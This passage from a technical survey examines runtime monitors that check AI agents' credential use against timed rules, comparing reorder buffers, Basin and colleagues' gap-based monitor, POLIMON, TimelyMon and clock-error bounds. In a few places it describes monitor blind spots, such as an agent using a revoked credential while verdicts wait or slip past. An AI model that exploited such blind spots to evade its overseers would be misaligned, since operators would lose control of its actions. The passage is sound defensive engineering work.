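The speed tests used 60-second logs with up to 900,000 events per second and a rule that reached at most three seconds into the past. The tests with reordering delayed each event by a random amount of up to one, two or four seconds and inserted watermarks every one, two or four seconds. As the waiting-time formula predicts, the maximum delay and the interval between watermarks together set a minimum for the worst latency, which more hardware can't reduce.

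Another test replayed one day of a real log, containing 9.5 million events, from a Nokia project that collected phone data. The replay ran 3,000 to 7,000 times faster than the original recording. At the same maximum latency, the system handled about 330,000 events per second with one input stream and 770,000 with two. The reorder buffers added less than a second of delay. However, the Nokia events arrived in order and the rule in that test was trivial, so this delay includes sorting but not waiting for late records.

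Throughput is unlikely to be the obstacle for agent logs. A thousand agents each producing ten records a second would generate 10,000 records a second, a small fraction of what this system handled. Watermarks also pass through a system quickly. Akidau and colleagues measured roughly a tenth of a second per processing stage in Flink, and between half a second and one second in Google's Cloud Dataflow. For a source such as CloudTrail, nearly all the delay comes from L.

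### Violations that wait in the buffer

The main objection to waiting and sorting is that the buffer may already contain proof of a violation that the monitor has not yet reported. Basin and colleagues raise this objection in their work on out-of-order streams. Reese and colleagues make the same criticism, noting that the monitor is idle while it waits for delayed events.

Once the monitor has received records showing that k was used within ten seconds after its revocation, no missing record can undo the violation. In the example log, the revocation at 108 arrives at 113, when the buffer already contains the forbidden uses at 109 and 112.5. Both violations are certain at that point, but with L = 10 seconds the monitor reports them at 119 and 122.5. With L = 15 minutes, it reports them almost 15 minutes after the revocation record arrives, and the agent could keep using the revoked credential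 in the meantime.

The objection is weaker for Rule 1. That rule is violated when an approval is missing, and the approval might still arrive until t + L, so reporting a violation earlier would be a guess. The same is true of a missing release under Rule 3.

Rule 2 is more prone to unnecessary delay if its sources differ in speed. Suppose approvals arrive within ten seconds but the operator allows 15 minutes for revocations. By 122.5, every approval that could cover the use at 112.5 has arrived, and the only one is too old to cover it. The use violates Rule 2 whatever the revocation records contain, but the buffer still holds it until 1012.5 to wait for them.

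## Can a monitor decide while records are still missing?

Basin and colleagues' monitor for out-of-order streams avoids the delays of a reorder buffer by processing each record on arrival. It tracks the periods of event time for which it has no information and gives a verdict once nothing in those periods could change it.

### Time points and gaps

The monitor stores its information as a sequence of entries in order of event time. An entry is either a time point, which is a single instant with an event, or a knowledge gap, which is an interval where anything may have happened. At the start, one gap covers all time from 0 onwards. Three steps refine the sequence:

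- When a record arrives for time t, the monitor splits the gap around t into an earlier gap, a new time point and a later gap.
- When the monitor has proof that nothing happened in a gap, it removes the gap.
- When the monitor receives facts about a time point, such as "k was approved", it adds them to that time point.

The order of arrival doesn't affect the result. If the use at 107 arrives first, the monitor stores a gap, the time point 107 and another gap. The approval at 100 then splits the earlier gap, which leaves five entries (gap, 100, gap, 107, gap). The monitor ends up with the same entries if the approval arrives first. The last gap always remains because more events can still happen after the latest one.

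In this model every time point has a different timestamp, so someone has to break ties before the records reach the monitor. So in the examples below, a record of a use at 109 also means that no approval or revocation happened at 109.

### Calculating with "unknown"

The monitor evaluates formulas with three truth values: true, false and unknown. It combines them by the rules of strong Kleene logic, in which "not" swaps true and false and leaves unknown as it is. The other connectives work like this:

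| A | B | A and B | A or B | A implies B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | true |
| true | false | false | true | false |
| true | unknown | unknown | true | unknown |
| false | true | false | true | true |
| false | false | false | false | true |
| false | unknown | false | unknown | true |
| unknown | true | unknown | true | true |
| unknown | false | false | unknown | unknown |
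| unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |

The temporal operators need more care, because a gap may turn out to contain no events, one event or many. To evaluate "φ since[a,b] ψ" at time t, the monitor goes through all entries up to t and applies four tests to each:

| Test | If the entry is a time point | If the entry is a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Is there an event here? | true | unknown |
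| Is the distance to t within [a,b]? | true or false | true if this holds for the whole gap, false if it holds for no part of it, otherwise unknown |
| Is ψ true here? | whatever the records show | unknown, if ψ is a simple event such as approve(k) |
| Is φ true at every later event up to t? | false if φ is false at a later time point; otherwise unknown if a later gap could hold an event where φ is false | the same |

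The monitor joins the four results with "and", and then joins the results for all entries with "or". A gap can therefore make the formula unknown, but it can never make it true. For the three credential rules, this leads to the following conditions for a verdict on a use:

| Rule | "Satisfied" requires | "Violated" requires |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | a recorded approval in the ten seconds before the use | no recorded approval and no gap in those ten seconds |
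| Rule 2 | a recorded approval in the ten seconds before the use, with no recorded revocation and no gap after it | no recorded approval and no gap in those ten seconds, or in the shorter time since a recorded revocation |
| Rule 3 | a recorded release in the ten seconds after the use | no recorded release and no gap in those ten seconds |

Under Rule 1, the monitor can report "satisfied" from a single approval record, whatever else is missing, because "true or unknown" is true. Reporting a violation takes much more evidence, since any open gap in the window could contain an approval. Rule 3 has the same imbalance, but its window runs in the opposite direction in time. Both verdicts are harder to reach under Rule 2, because a gap after the approval could contain a revocation.

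### Why later records cannot overturn a verdict

Basin and colleagues prove that when the monitor refines its sequence by any of the three steps, a formula's value at a given time either stays the same or changes from unknown to true or false. They also prove that if the monitor's value is true or false, the formula, under its ordinary meaning, has that value on every complete trace that fits the records received so far.

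A verdict from this monitor is therefore final, whereas buffering records for a guessed waiting time can produce a false one. This guarantee holds only if no source reports an event that didn't happen, no two records contradict each other, and the timestamps are right.

The theorems lead to two requirements for a monitor. A monitor is observationally sound if each verdict it gives matches the three-valued result for the information it has at that moment. It is observationally complete if it gives a verdict as soon as that result is true or false. Observational soundness implies ordinary soundness. Observational completeness is weaker than guaranteeing the earliest possible verdict, which no monitor can do for all of MTL. Basin and colleagues prove that their algorithm meets both requirements.

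One consequence is that two formulas with the same ordinary meaning can produce verdicts at different times. Suppose a policy allows ten seconds for the release after a use with a recent approval, and five seconds after any other use. An author could write it in either of these ways:

- (recent approval and release within ten seconds) or (no recent approval and release within five seconds)
- (recent approval implies release within ten seconds) and (no recent approval implies release within five seconds)

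If the release comes after four seconds, the use complies whether or not it was approved. While the approval is unknown, the version with "implies" is already true, but the version with "or" is still unknown because each half is "unknown and true". A designer who wants early verdicts should therefore test different wordings of a rule on incomplete logs.

### How a source proves that nothing happened

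To remove a gap, the monitor needs evidence that no events occurred in it. In Basin and colleagues' design, each source numbers its events consecutively and puts this sequence number in each record. If the monitor has records 8 and 9 from a source, with times 107 and 109, that source had no events between those times. If it has records 8 and 10 but not 9, an event is missing and the gap remains.

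A source with nothing to report sends "alive" messages, which contain a time and the current count. These serve the same purpose as heartbeats but, unlike heartbeats, can safely arrive before a record that was sent earlier, because the monitor can tell from the count that a record is missing.

The monitor removes a gap only when it can confirm that it has every source's records for the whole gap. For each source, it stores the intervals for which it has all the records, and merges neighbouring intervals as the missing records arrive.

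Each Claude Code process starts its numbering from zero, so the monitor would have to treat each process as a separate source. Basin and colleagues assume a fixed set of known sources. New processes can break this assumption, but the paper describes a simple extension in which a new source registers and waits for confirmation before acting.

The numbers must also follow the order of event times. Claude Code's numbers don't if the monitor uses the start of a call as its event time. For example, if one call runs from 107 to 115 and a parallel call runs from 109 to 110, the shorter one finishes first and gets the lower number, say 8, while the longer one gets 9. If record 7 has the time 105, the monitor would treat the interval between records 7 and 8 as empty and remove that gap, although call 9 started at 107. Its verdicts would then no longer be reliable. A separate record at the start of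 each call would avoid this.

A filter between the source and the monitor causes a milder problem if it discards irrelevant records. The monitor treats their sequence numbers as missing and leaves the gaps open, so the filter has to renumber the records it keeps.

A source that crashes must recover its count from permanent storage. If it may have crashed while saving the count, Basin and colleagues recommend adding one to the stored count. This can leave a gap that never closes, but it can't produce a false verdict. The monitor can restart with no information and still give only sound verdicts. If it saved the records it received, it can replay them in any order.

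### The example log

Suppose the agent's software records uses and releases, and two separate services record approvals and revocations. All three sources report a count of 0 in an "alive" message at time 99. The two services send further "alive" messages at 115 and 125, which arrive 0.1 seconds later. The six records arrive as before, with the approval 9.6 seconds late and the revocation 5.

| Arrival time | Message | New verdicts on uses |
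|---|---|---|
| 107.1 | use(k) at 107 | none |
| 109.1 | use(k) at 109 | none |
| 109.6 | approve(k) at 100 | Rule 1: satisfied at 107 and 109 |
| 112.6 | use(k) at 112.5 | none |
| 113.0 | revoke(k) at 108 | none |
| 115.1 | both services alive at 115, each with count 1 | Rule 1: violated at 112.5; Rule 2: satisfied at 107, violated at 109 and 112.5 |
| 121.1 | release(k) at 121 | Rule 3: satisfied at 112.5 |
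| 125.1 | both services alive at 125, each with count 1 | Rule 3: violated at 107 and 109 |

When the approval arrives at 109.6, the monitor can decide Rule 1 for two uses, although it still has no information about most of the preceding ten seconds. It can't yet decide Rule 2 for either use, because k might have been revoked soon after the approval.

The revocation record arrives at 113.0, but it doesn't yet prove that the use at 109 violates Rule 2, because a new approval at 108.5 would have made the use legitimate. The monitor has to wait until it can remove the gap between 108 and 109. It would reach the same verdict even if the original approval record were lost, leaving a known gap before 108. Under the stricter rule against any use within ten seconds after a revocation, the monitor would report two violations at 113.0.

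A buffer could treat the same "alive" messages as watermarks. It would then give all six verdicts under Rules 1 and 2 at 115.1, and all three under Rule 3 at 125.1. The gap-based monitor is faster for three of the nine verdicts, by 5.5 seconds for two and four seconds for the third. All three are "satisfied" verdicts that depend on a record being present. Verdicts that depend on a record being absent take as long with the gap-based monitor as with an accurate buffer.

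The gap-based monitor's advantage over a shared buffer grows when one source is slow. If revocations come through CloudTrail five minutes late, a buffer shared by all sources delays every verdict by at least five minutes, but the gap-based monitor still accepts the first two uses under Rule 1 at 109.6.

Violations of Rule 1 don't benefit in the same way, because a gap in this model means the monitor has no information about any kind of event. The monitor can't store that an interval contains no approvals but may contain revocations. If one monitor reads all three sources, the gap between 109 and 112.5 stays open until the revocation service has accounted for it, even if the approval service already has.

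For the same reason, if revocations may take 15 minutes to arrive, the gap-based monitor takes as long as the buffer to report that the use at 112.5 violates Rule 2. A simple remedy is to run a second monitor for Rule 1 that reads only approval and use records, since every violation of Rule 1 also violates Rule 2.

Rule 3 needs only the agent's own records. A monitor reading only those would report the first two violations at 121.1, when the release arrives with the next number after the last use. Under the formal definition, an "alive" message at 118 would not be enough to report them earlier, because the gap after 112.5 has no end until another event occurs, and the definition has no step for shortening a gap. A source could instead log a harmless event at 118 to create a time point there.

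### Records that never arrive

If a record never arrives, the gap around it never closes. Suppose the approval service's "alive" messages show a count of 1 at 105 and a count of 2 at 110, but record 2 is lost. An approval happened between those times, either of k or of another credential. The uses at 107 and 109 still satisfy Rule 1 because of the approval at 100, but the verdict on the use at 112.5 stays unknown permanently because the monitor can't determine whether the lost approval was of k.

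Basin and colleagues point out that even with unlimited time, the records that arrive can fit more than one trace. Here they would fit both a trace in which k was approved again at 108.5 and one in which it was not. No algorithm could determine which trace occurred, so "unknown" is the only correct answer.

Because Rule 1 has a time limit, a gap in the records can affect verdicts only for a limited time. For example, a gap that ends at 110 can't affect a use after 120. Without the limit in Rule 2, an open gap would prevent "satisfied" verdicts until the next approval of k. Frequent "alive" messages also help because they narrow down when the lost event happened.

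Sequence numbers allow better results than the discouraging ones Kauffman and colleagues obtained for channels that lose events without a trace. With them, the monitor reports a violation of Rule 1 only if no record from the relevant ten seconds is missing, so some uses never receive a verdict.

The monitor outputs only "true" and "false", so uses without a verdict are easy to overlook. An operator who looks only at reported violations would treat them as compliant. It would be safer to list every use that still has no verdict after, say, a minute, together with the source whose records are missing. A gap in the sequence numbers shows that a record is missing, but not whether it is lost or late, so someone has to decide when to stop waiting.

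*A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (Garg, Jia and Datta, 2011) describes an earlier algorithm for auditing incomplete logs, which also treats each basic statement as true, false or unknown. The algorithm checks whatever the log can settle and returns a shorter "residual" policy with the conditions that remain. When the log grows, the auditor runs the algorithm again on the residual policy.

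Garg and colleagues prove that this algorithm always terminates and that every extension of the log satisfies the original policy exactly when it satisfies the residual one. They also prove that the residual policy contains only basic statements whose truth can't be determined from the log.

Their method covers conditions that need human judgement, which no late record could supply. Suppose Rule 1 also required the approval to cover the purpose of the use. For the example log, the algorithm could check the times and leave a person to decide, for each of the uses at 107 and 109, whether the approval at 100 covered its purpose. It could reject the use at 112.5 without asking anyone, provided that the log contained every approval.

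Garg and colleagues applied the method to the 84 clauses about transmitting information in HIPAA, the American health-records privacy law. They estimated that it could automatically settle every basic statement in 17 clauses, and at least 80 per cent of those statements in another 24.

Garg and colleagues designed their algorithm for audits after the fact. They say it can also run at each event if the policy needs no human judgement and imposes no future obligations, and if it receives all relevant past logs. Basin and colleagues consider the algorithm unsuitable for live use because it doesn't process logs incrementally. They also object that it can't treat a kind of event as unknown for only part of the time, which is the usual situation when records are late.

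### A graph of unfinished evaluations

Basin and colleagues' monitor keeps a graph instead of re-evaluating the whole formula for every record. The graph has a node for each pair of a subformula and an entry in the sequence. Each node works like a logic gate. It stores true, false or unknown, and edges connect it to the nodes its value depends on.

For example, after the revocation arrives at 113.0, the node for "once[0,10] approve(k)" at 112.5 depends on four gaps: from 100 to 107, from 107 to 108, from 108 to 109 and from 109 to 112.5. When the monitor removes a gap, it deletes its edge. Once no edges are left, the node becomes false, and the monitor passes this value up to the implication and reports a violation. If a new approval at 111 arrived before then, the monitor would split the last gap, mark the new time point as true, pass that value up and report "satisfied" while the other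 gaps were still open.

The remaining edges also show why a verdict is unknown. At 113.0, the Rule 2 verdict on the use at 109 depends only on the gap between 108 and 109, so an operator could see which few records to look for.

Splitting a gap takes the most work. The monitor copies all the gap's nodes for each of the two smaller gaps and the new time point, then rechecks the time limits. For example, the gap from 100 to 107 lies partly outside the ten-second window before the use at 112.5. If an event at 102 split it, the monitor would exclude the part before 102 from the evaluation.

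The monitor needs variables to match credentials. *Runtime Verification of Temporal Properties over Out-of-order Data Streams* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) extended an earlier version of the method with a "freeze" quantifier, which stores a value from the current event for later comparison. Rule 1 becomes "freeze the credential of this event as c; if the event is use(c), then once[0,10] approve(c)". The graph then needs separate nodes for each stored credential. The monitor passes stored values down from the whole formula to its parts, and passes truth values back up.

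Variables also make the problem harder in theory. Computing the three-valued result takes polynomial time without variables but is PSPACE-complete with them, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. All known algorithms for PSPACE-complete problems take exponential time in the worst case.

The hardness proof uses a log with the value 0 at one time and 1 at another. "At some time, freeze the value as x" then means "for some x", and "at every time, freeze the value as x" means "for every x". Nesting these phrases produces logic problems known to be PSPACE-complete. Rule 1 stores a single value and has no such nesting, so this worst case has little bearing on it.

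### Speed of the first prototype

Basin and colleagues tested a prototype on a desktop computer with artificial banking logs, each covering 60 seconds. They used four rules about transactions above $2,000:

| Rule in the test | Requirement after such a transaction | Effect of disorder on running time |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | the bank reports it within three seconds | small |
| P2 | the customer makes no other transaction above $2,000 for five seconds | small |
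| P3 | the customer makes no further transaction until the bank reports this one | large |
| P4 | the bank reports each of the customer's transactions in the next six seconds within three seconds | large |

P1 has the same form as Rule 3, with a report in place of the release. At 100 events a second, the prototype checked an ordered log against P1 in less than a second. When the researchers added random delays with a standard deviation of ten time units, it took about two seconds. P3 and P4 cover longer periods and require storing values at two levels of the formula, and their running times rose steeply as the records became more disordered. Memory use reached almost one gigabyte in some of these tests, partly because records arrived faster than the prototype could process them.

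For versions of the rules without data values, the running time grew only in proportion to the number of events, and receiving events out of order made little difference. These versions are easier to satisfy, though, because one report can count for several transactions.

MonPoly, which needs sorted input, was up to a thousand times faster than the prototype on ordered logs with data, and less than five times faster on those without. Basin and colleagues attribute the difference partly to years of optimisation in MonPoly and partly to its simpler task. They conclude that the prototype can handle hundreds of events a second with data and several thousand without. A thousand agents that each produced ten records a second would overload it unless the operator divided the records among many monitors, for example by credential.

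### POLIMON

*POLÍMON* (Klaedtke, 2024) describes a successor with the same logic and guarantees that is often five to ten times as fast as the prototype. One reason is that each node now stores a single outgoing edge and the program works out the others when needed, so splitting a gap changes less of the graph. Another is that the tool divides the work into five stages that run in parallel: reading a record, interpreting it, finding the gaps it closes, updating the graph and reporting verdicts. The user can choose either sequence numbers or watermarks for closing gaps.

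An example log in the paper shows how POLIMON handles a missing record. The rule says that an agent who issues a ticket must wait 100 milliseconds before issuing another. Record 4 is delayed, so POLIMON receives records 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6 first. Bob issued the tickets in records 2 and 5, which are 88 milliseconds apart. POLIMON reports that violation as soon as it receives record 5, because record 4 could not change the verdict. It gives no verdict on Charlie's ticket in record 3, because the missing record falls within the 100 milliseconds after it. When record 4 arrives, it shows that Charlie issued another ticket after 12 milliseconds. POLIMON would have wrongly cleared the ticket in record 3 if it had assumed that the gap was empty.

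Klaedtke also ran POLIMON on disordered streams for ten minutes of event time, at 200 events a second. For a version of P4 without data, each of the five stages took less than ten microseconds for almost every event. With data, updating the graph took around a millisecond for most events. At that speed, POLIMON could process about a thousand events a second for one of the hardest rules tested. In both runs, the graph's size stayed under a roughly constant limit, though that limit rises as more records arrive out of order.

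Without data, POLIMON is about as fast as MonPoly on ordered logs. With data, MonPoly is generally much faster, except on P3, where it was considerably slower and could check only a variant of P3. MonPoly's speed matters less if the operator has to buffer records for 15 minutes to wait for the slowest source.

### TimelyMon

POLIMON's logic allows only one value of each kind at each time point, such as one credential and one customer. *TimelyMon*, by Reese and colleagues, supports MFOTL with the same restrictions as MonPoly, so a time point can contain any number of events. It also processes events one at a time, in whatever order they arrive.

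TimelyMon turns each operator of the formula into a small program and connects these programs in a network. Several workers run the whole network in parallel, each on part of the data. For "use(c) and once[0,10] revoke(c)", the network sends all records with the same value of c to the same worker, which outputs a match as soon as it has both records and their times. This makes TimelyMon well suited to rules that only forbid actions.

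Rule 1 benefits less. To find its violations, the operator would give TimelyMon the formula "use(c) and not once[0,10] approve(c)". Reese and colleagues explain that the program for "and not" must wait for every result of the negated part at that position. The gap-based monitor likewise has to wait for proof that an approval is absent. Because TimelyMon outputs only the matches for its formula, it also wouldn't report early that a use complies.

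TimelyMon also requires each record to include its position in the true trace as well as its timestamp. A program that merges all records can add the position, but an approval service can't, because it has no count of the events other sources recorded before its own. POLIMON requires only the time, the source and the source's count of its own events.

Reese and colleagues tested TimelyMon on artificial logs with up to 500 positions and 1,000 events at each. Its results matched those of VeriMon, the formally verified monitor. With one worker and ordered input, TimelyMon's running time grew faster with the length of the log than MonPoly's, but more slowly than VeriMon's. For a log with some delayed events, adding a second worker cut the running time by almost 40 per cent. Delaying a quarter of the events by up to five positions had little effect, but shuffling all events individually slowed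 TimelyMon considerably.

They also counted how many results each tool had produced after every position of an ordered log. TimelyMon never had fewer results than MonPoly, and on one formula it had 247 more on average. That formula covers events up to 30 time units in the future, and MonPoly waits until that period is over even if it already has a match.

In the test on live Wikipedia edits, the rule matched accounts not labelled as bots that made five edits in a row, one to two seconds apart. TimelyMon ran for 13 minutes, used at most 54 megabytes of memory, and reported matches continuously. It didn't need to know how late an edit could be, because this rule doesn't require proof that an event didn't happen. On the same stream, TimelyMon could not have confirmed a violation of a rule like Rule 1 without an additional assumption about lateness.

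The two tools differ in what they can express, what input they need and what they report:

| | POLIMON | TimelyMon |
|---|---|---|
| Data at one position | one value of each kind | any number of events |
| Equal timestamps | not allowed | allowed |
| Required with each record | time, source and sequence number | time and position in the trace |
| Output | "true" or "false" for each event | values that match the formula |
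| Future operators without a time limit | yes | yes |
| Parallel work | five stages | several workers, each on part of the data |
| Availability | source code by agreement, free for nonprofit use | public |

POLIMON suits the three credential rules better. Each record concerns one credential, and an operator deciding whether to suspend an agent can use an early "satisfied" as well as an early "violated". TimelyMon is better for policies that combine many events at one position, provided that something upstream assigns the positions.

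### Monitors that exchange their records

Both tools collect all records in one place. In *Distributed monitoring of timed properties*, Henry, Jéron and colleagues instead study a system in which each component has its own monitor and the monitors send one another the events they record. The rules are timed automata, which are state machines with clocks, and each monitor gives a verdict on the whole run rather than on each use.

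Their algorithm works more like a buffer than like the gap-based method. A monitor takes the latest timestamp received from each component, picks the earliest of these, and subtracts ε, the largest possible error of any clock. It evaluates the rule only up to that time. If the latest timestamps are 112.5 from the agent's software, 110 from the approval service and 108 from the revocation service, and ε is half a second, the monitor evaluates events up to 107.5. An approval record for a use after 107.5 would have no effect yet, even if that record alone could settle Rule 1.

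The method also requires channels that lose no messages and keep each component's messages in order. Henry and colleagues suggest numbering the messages to detect losses, but their guarantees don't cover a record that never arrives. They had not yet implemented the algorithm, so there are no running times to compare with those of POLIMON or TimelyMon.

Their approach gives sound verdicts even when the components' clocks disagree by a limited amount. A monitor can report that a rule is true, false or, if some possible orders of the events satisfy the rule and others violate it, inconclusive. It can also give provisional verdicts, such as "possibly true", which means that the final verdict may still be "inconclusive" but can't be "false". Basin and colleagues' monitor treats every timestamp as exact, so a wrong clock can make its verdict wrong even when it has closed all its gaps correctly.

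## What if the clocks that stamp the records disagree?

A reorder buffer depends on correct event times as much as a gap-based monitor does, and waiting longer doesn't help if the clock that stamped an event is wrong.

A clock error also distorts a record's measured lateness, because the event time and the arrival time usually come from different clocks. Suppose the approval service's clock is two seconds slow and a record takes one second to arrive. The record then appears to be three seconds late. A buffer that allows two seconds would easily cover the real delay, but its watermark has already passed the record's timestamp. An operator therefore has to increase L by the largest disagreement between the two clocks.

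### How wrong can a measured age be?

Let ε be the most by which any clock differs from true time. If ε is half a second, an approval stamped 100 happened between 99.5 and 100.5, and a use stamped 109 happened between 108.5 and 109.5. Subtracting the timestamps gives an age of nine seconds, but the true age could be anything from eight to ten. In general, for a measured age d:

d − 2ε ≤ true age ≤ d + 2ε

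The factor of two covers the worst case, in which one clock is fast by ε and the other is slow by ε.

Rule 1 accepts true ages from 0 to 10 seconds. For a use with a single approval in the log, this gives the following bands:

| Measured age d | Rule 1 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| below −2ε | violated | the approval certainly came after the use |
| from −2ε to just under 2ε | undecided | either event may have come first |
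| from 2ε to 10 − 2ε | satisfied | the whole range of true ages lies in the window |
| above 10 − 2ε, up to 10 + 2ε | undecided | the approval may or may not have expired |
| above 10 + 2ε | violated | the approval had certainly expired |

On the example log, an error bound of half a second does no harm, but a bound of 1.5 seconds leaves two of the three uses undecided:

| Use at | Measured age | True age if ε = 0.5 | Rule 1 | True age if ε = 1.5 | Rule 1 |
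|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 107 | 7 | 6 to 8 | satisfied | 4 to 10 | satisfied |
| 109 | 9 | 8 to 10 | satisfied | 6 to 12 | undecided |
| 112.5 | 12.5 | 11.5 to 13.5 | violated | 9.5 to 15.5 | undecided |

Once ε exceeds 2.5 seconds, the "satisfied" band disappears, and no single approval is enough to prove that a use complied. The width of the undecided bands depends on ε, not on the length of the window, so the same clock disagreement would barely affect a rule about consent in the last 24 hours.

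Rule 2 is more sensitive because it depends on the order of a revocation and a use, which may be close together. The revocation at 108 is one second away from the uses at 107 and 109, so the monitor can determine their order only if ε is below half a second. With ε = 1.5, Rule 2 is undecided for both uses. At 112.5, Rule 1 is undecided but Rule 2 is still certainly violated, because the revocation's timestamp is 8 seconds after the approval's and 4.5 seconds before the use's, and clock errors can change those gaps by at most 3 seconds.

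Clock disagreement may not affect Rule 3. If the agent's software stamps both the use and the release, a constant error in its clock cancels out when the monitor subtracts one time from the other. The error matters only if someone corrects the clock between the two events.

Two approvals can also show together that a use complied when neither does alone. Suppose ε is half a second and the approval service stamped one approval 0.5 seconds before the use and another 9.5 seconds before it. The newer approval may have come after the use, and the older one may have expired. But the newer one can have come after the use only if the measured ages are too large, and the older one can have expired only if they are too small. If the service's clock error was the same both times, at least one approval was valid, so the use complied. A monitor that evaluates each approval separately and combines the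 results as "unknown or unknown" would not detect that.

The distinction between certain and uncertain order goes back at least to Stoller's *Detecting Global Predicates in Distributed Systems with Clocks*, which used approximately synchronised clocks to define "definitely occurred before" and "possibly occurred before". *Efficient Monitoring of Timed Properties* represents the uncertainty by replacing each exact time in the monitor's input with an interval that has whole-number ends. An approval in [99,101] and a use in [108,110] are between 7 and 11 seconds apart, so Rule 1 would be undecided.

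### Measuring against a single clock

The loss is smaller if one component makes the decision and the operator knows how far every other clock can differ from that component's clock. *Before Agents Act* (He and Yu, 2026) studies a gateway that lets an agent change shared infrastructure only while the evidence for the change is fresh. In its main example, an agent wants to switch a database to a standby copy. One check measures how far the copy lags behind. It takes 1.2 seconds, and its result stays valid for five seconds. Another check tests whether the old database is isolated, which takes six seconds. If the lag check runs first, its result expires before the isolation check ends.

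He and Yu prove exactly when a finished set of checks leaves a suitable moment to act:

latest completion + preparation + execution + ε ≤ earliest expiry

A check's result expires at the time of observation plus the period of validity. In the improved schedule, the lag check runs from 6.0 to 7.2 seconds, and all the checks have finished by 7.2. If the lag check reads the database as soon as it starts, its result expires at 11.0 seconds, which leaves 3.8 seconds after the checks finish for preparation, execution and clock error combined.

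The theorem subtracts ε only once because He and Yu define ε as the largest difference between an observer's clock and the gateway's clock. Two observers' clocks can each differ from the gateway's by ε in opposite directions, so comparing their timestamps directly requires allowing for an error of up to 2ε.

Suppose the gateway stamps each use of k, and the approval service's clock is within 1.5 seconds of the gateway's. The use at 112.5 then has a true age between 11 and 14 seconds, so it certainly violates Rule 1. The use at 109 has a true age between 7.5 and 10.5 seconds, so it remains undecided. This improvement requires the 1.5-second bound to apply to the difference between the two clocks. If each clock is only known to be within 1.5 seconds of true time, they may be three seconds apart, and stamping uses at the gateway brings no improvement. A gate that stamps both the approval and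 the use avoids the need to compare clocks.

A monitor can also time each arrival with its own clock instead of using the source clocks. *Efficient Runtime Verification of Real-Time Systems under Parametric Communication Delays* (2024) shows that this can give firm verdicts even if the channel's delay is unknown, provided that the delay varies by no more than a known amount, called the jitter. An equal delay for every record leaves the intervals between events unchanged, so only the jitter makes them uncertain. For example, with a jitter of 0.2 time units, the monitor in the paper can establish that either one event happened after time 10 or another happened before time 20.

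This may be more accurate than trusting several clocks if all of an agent's records travel over one steady connection. It fails on the example log, where the approval took 9.6 seconds to arrive and the uses took 0.1 seconds, so the jitter is at least 9.5 seconds, almost the whole window.

### Which formulas keep their verdicts?

The correctness proofs of ordinary MTL monitors assume exact timestamps. *On Real-Time Monitoring* (Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues, 2014) points out that this makes it unclear what the monitors' verdicts mean for a system with imprecise clocks. The paper identifies classes of formulas for which an existing monitor still supports correct conclusions about the system.

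A designer can often allow for clock error by changing the rule. In their work on out-of-order streams, Basin and colleagues consider a rule that every request must be acknowledged within 100 milliseconds, in a system where any two clocks differ by less than one millisecond. They rewrite the rule as "request implies once[0,1) eventually[0,101) acknowledgement", with times in milliseconds. The "eventually" operator allows an extra millisecond at the end. The "once" operator starts the search less than a millisecond before the request, in case the acknowledgement has an earlier timestamp than the request.

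This version prevents false alarms, but it also accepts an acknowledgement that really took 100.5 milliseconds. An operator who wants to know which verdicts are certain can run two versions of a rule side by side. For Rule 1 with ε = 0.5, they are:

- Tolerant version: use(c) implies (once[0,11] approve(c) or eventually[0,1] approve(c)).
- Strict version: use(c) implies once[1,9] approve(c).

A use that violates the tolerant version certainly broke Rule 1, and one that satisfies the strict version certainly complied. Any other use is undecided. The uses at 107 and 109 satisfy the strict version, and the one at 112.5 violates the tolerant version. MonPoly can check both versions without modification, though it has to do the work twice and wait one second to evaluate the "eventually". The method is sound, but it doesn't find every verdict that the data determine. For example, it would leave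 the case of the two approvals undecided.

Rule 2 needs more than a wider window for approvals. A revocation stamped just before a use may really have come after it, and one stamped just after an approval may have come before it. To avoid false alarms, the tolerant version has to ignore revocations within 2ε of either event. With ε = 0.5, it would no longer report the use at 109, which comes exactly one second after the revocation. An agent could then use a revoked credential for up to a second without raising an alarm. The operator has to accept either false alarms or missed violations, or else treat such uses as undecided.

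### How accurate are real clocks?

ε has to be a true bound for every clock involved. Heinzl and Nissl cite a 2007 study of about 8,000 web servers in which only about 74 per cent were within ten seconds of a reference clock. With errors like those, Rule 1 would be useless across servers. However, the study is old and covers public web servers that were not set up for comparing timestamps.

The usual remedy is the Network Time Protocol (NTP), which computers use to match their clocks to time servers. Basin and colleagues consider timestamps from existing clocks good enough for many rules with deadlines of seconds or even milliseconds. They note that NTP can keep clocks within one millisecond of each other on a local network, citing work from 1995. Over the public internet, errors are more typically tens of milliseconds, and congestion can occasionally push them above 100.

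A recent experiment shows how well this can work and how it can fail. In *Time, Causality, and Observability Failures in Distributed AI Inference Systems*, Sharma, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran a language model in a pipeline, with each stage on its own server in one rack. They aligned the clocks by hand to within a millisecond. They then added a fixed offset to the timestamps of the stage that ran the model and looked for impossible intervals, such as a message that appeared to arrive before it was sent.

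The tests covered clock offsets from 0 to 50 milliseconds. No impossible intervals appeared at offsets up to 3 milliseconds, but they were clearly present at 5 milliseconds. The pipeline kept producing correct output at almost the same speed, so ordinary performance monitoring would not have revealed the problem. The results were similar with two different messaging systems.

Sharma and colleagues explain the threshold by noting that timestamps give the right order only while two clocks differ by less than the shortest real interval between the events. In their pipeline that interval was mainly the time a message took to travel, which was a few milliseconds, so the threshold of 3 to 5 milliseconds is specific to their setup. Offsets of that size would matter for Rule 1 only when an approval was within milliseconds of expiring, but they could reverse the order of a revocation and a use that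 were milliseconds apart.

Before the controlled runs, automatic time services sometimes undid the manual alignment and left servers more than 600 milliseconds from the reference clock. This is more worrying for a ten-second rule. If every clock could be off by 0.6 seconds, the age of the approval at 109 would lie between 7.8 and 10.2 seconds, so Rule 1 would be undecided. Sharma and colleagues had to switch the automatic services off to keep the baseline stable. A production system can't leave them off for long, because its clocks would drift apart.

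In some of the experiment's longer runs, impossible intervals became rarer over time although the added offset stayed the same. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to the clocks drifting relative to each other. An operator therefore can't measure ε once and rely on the result indefinitely.

One proposed safeguard is a signal that switches to "unhealthy" if any impossible interval has occurred in the last 30 seconds. An agent's log allows a similar check. If Claude Code's record of a tool result is stamped earlier than the decision that allowed the call, at least one of the timestamps is wrong. The check misses clock errors that make the interval look longer, because a long interval is still possible.

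### What security detectors state about their clocks

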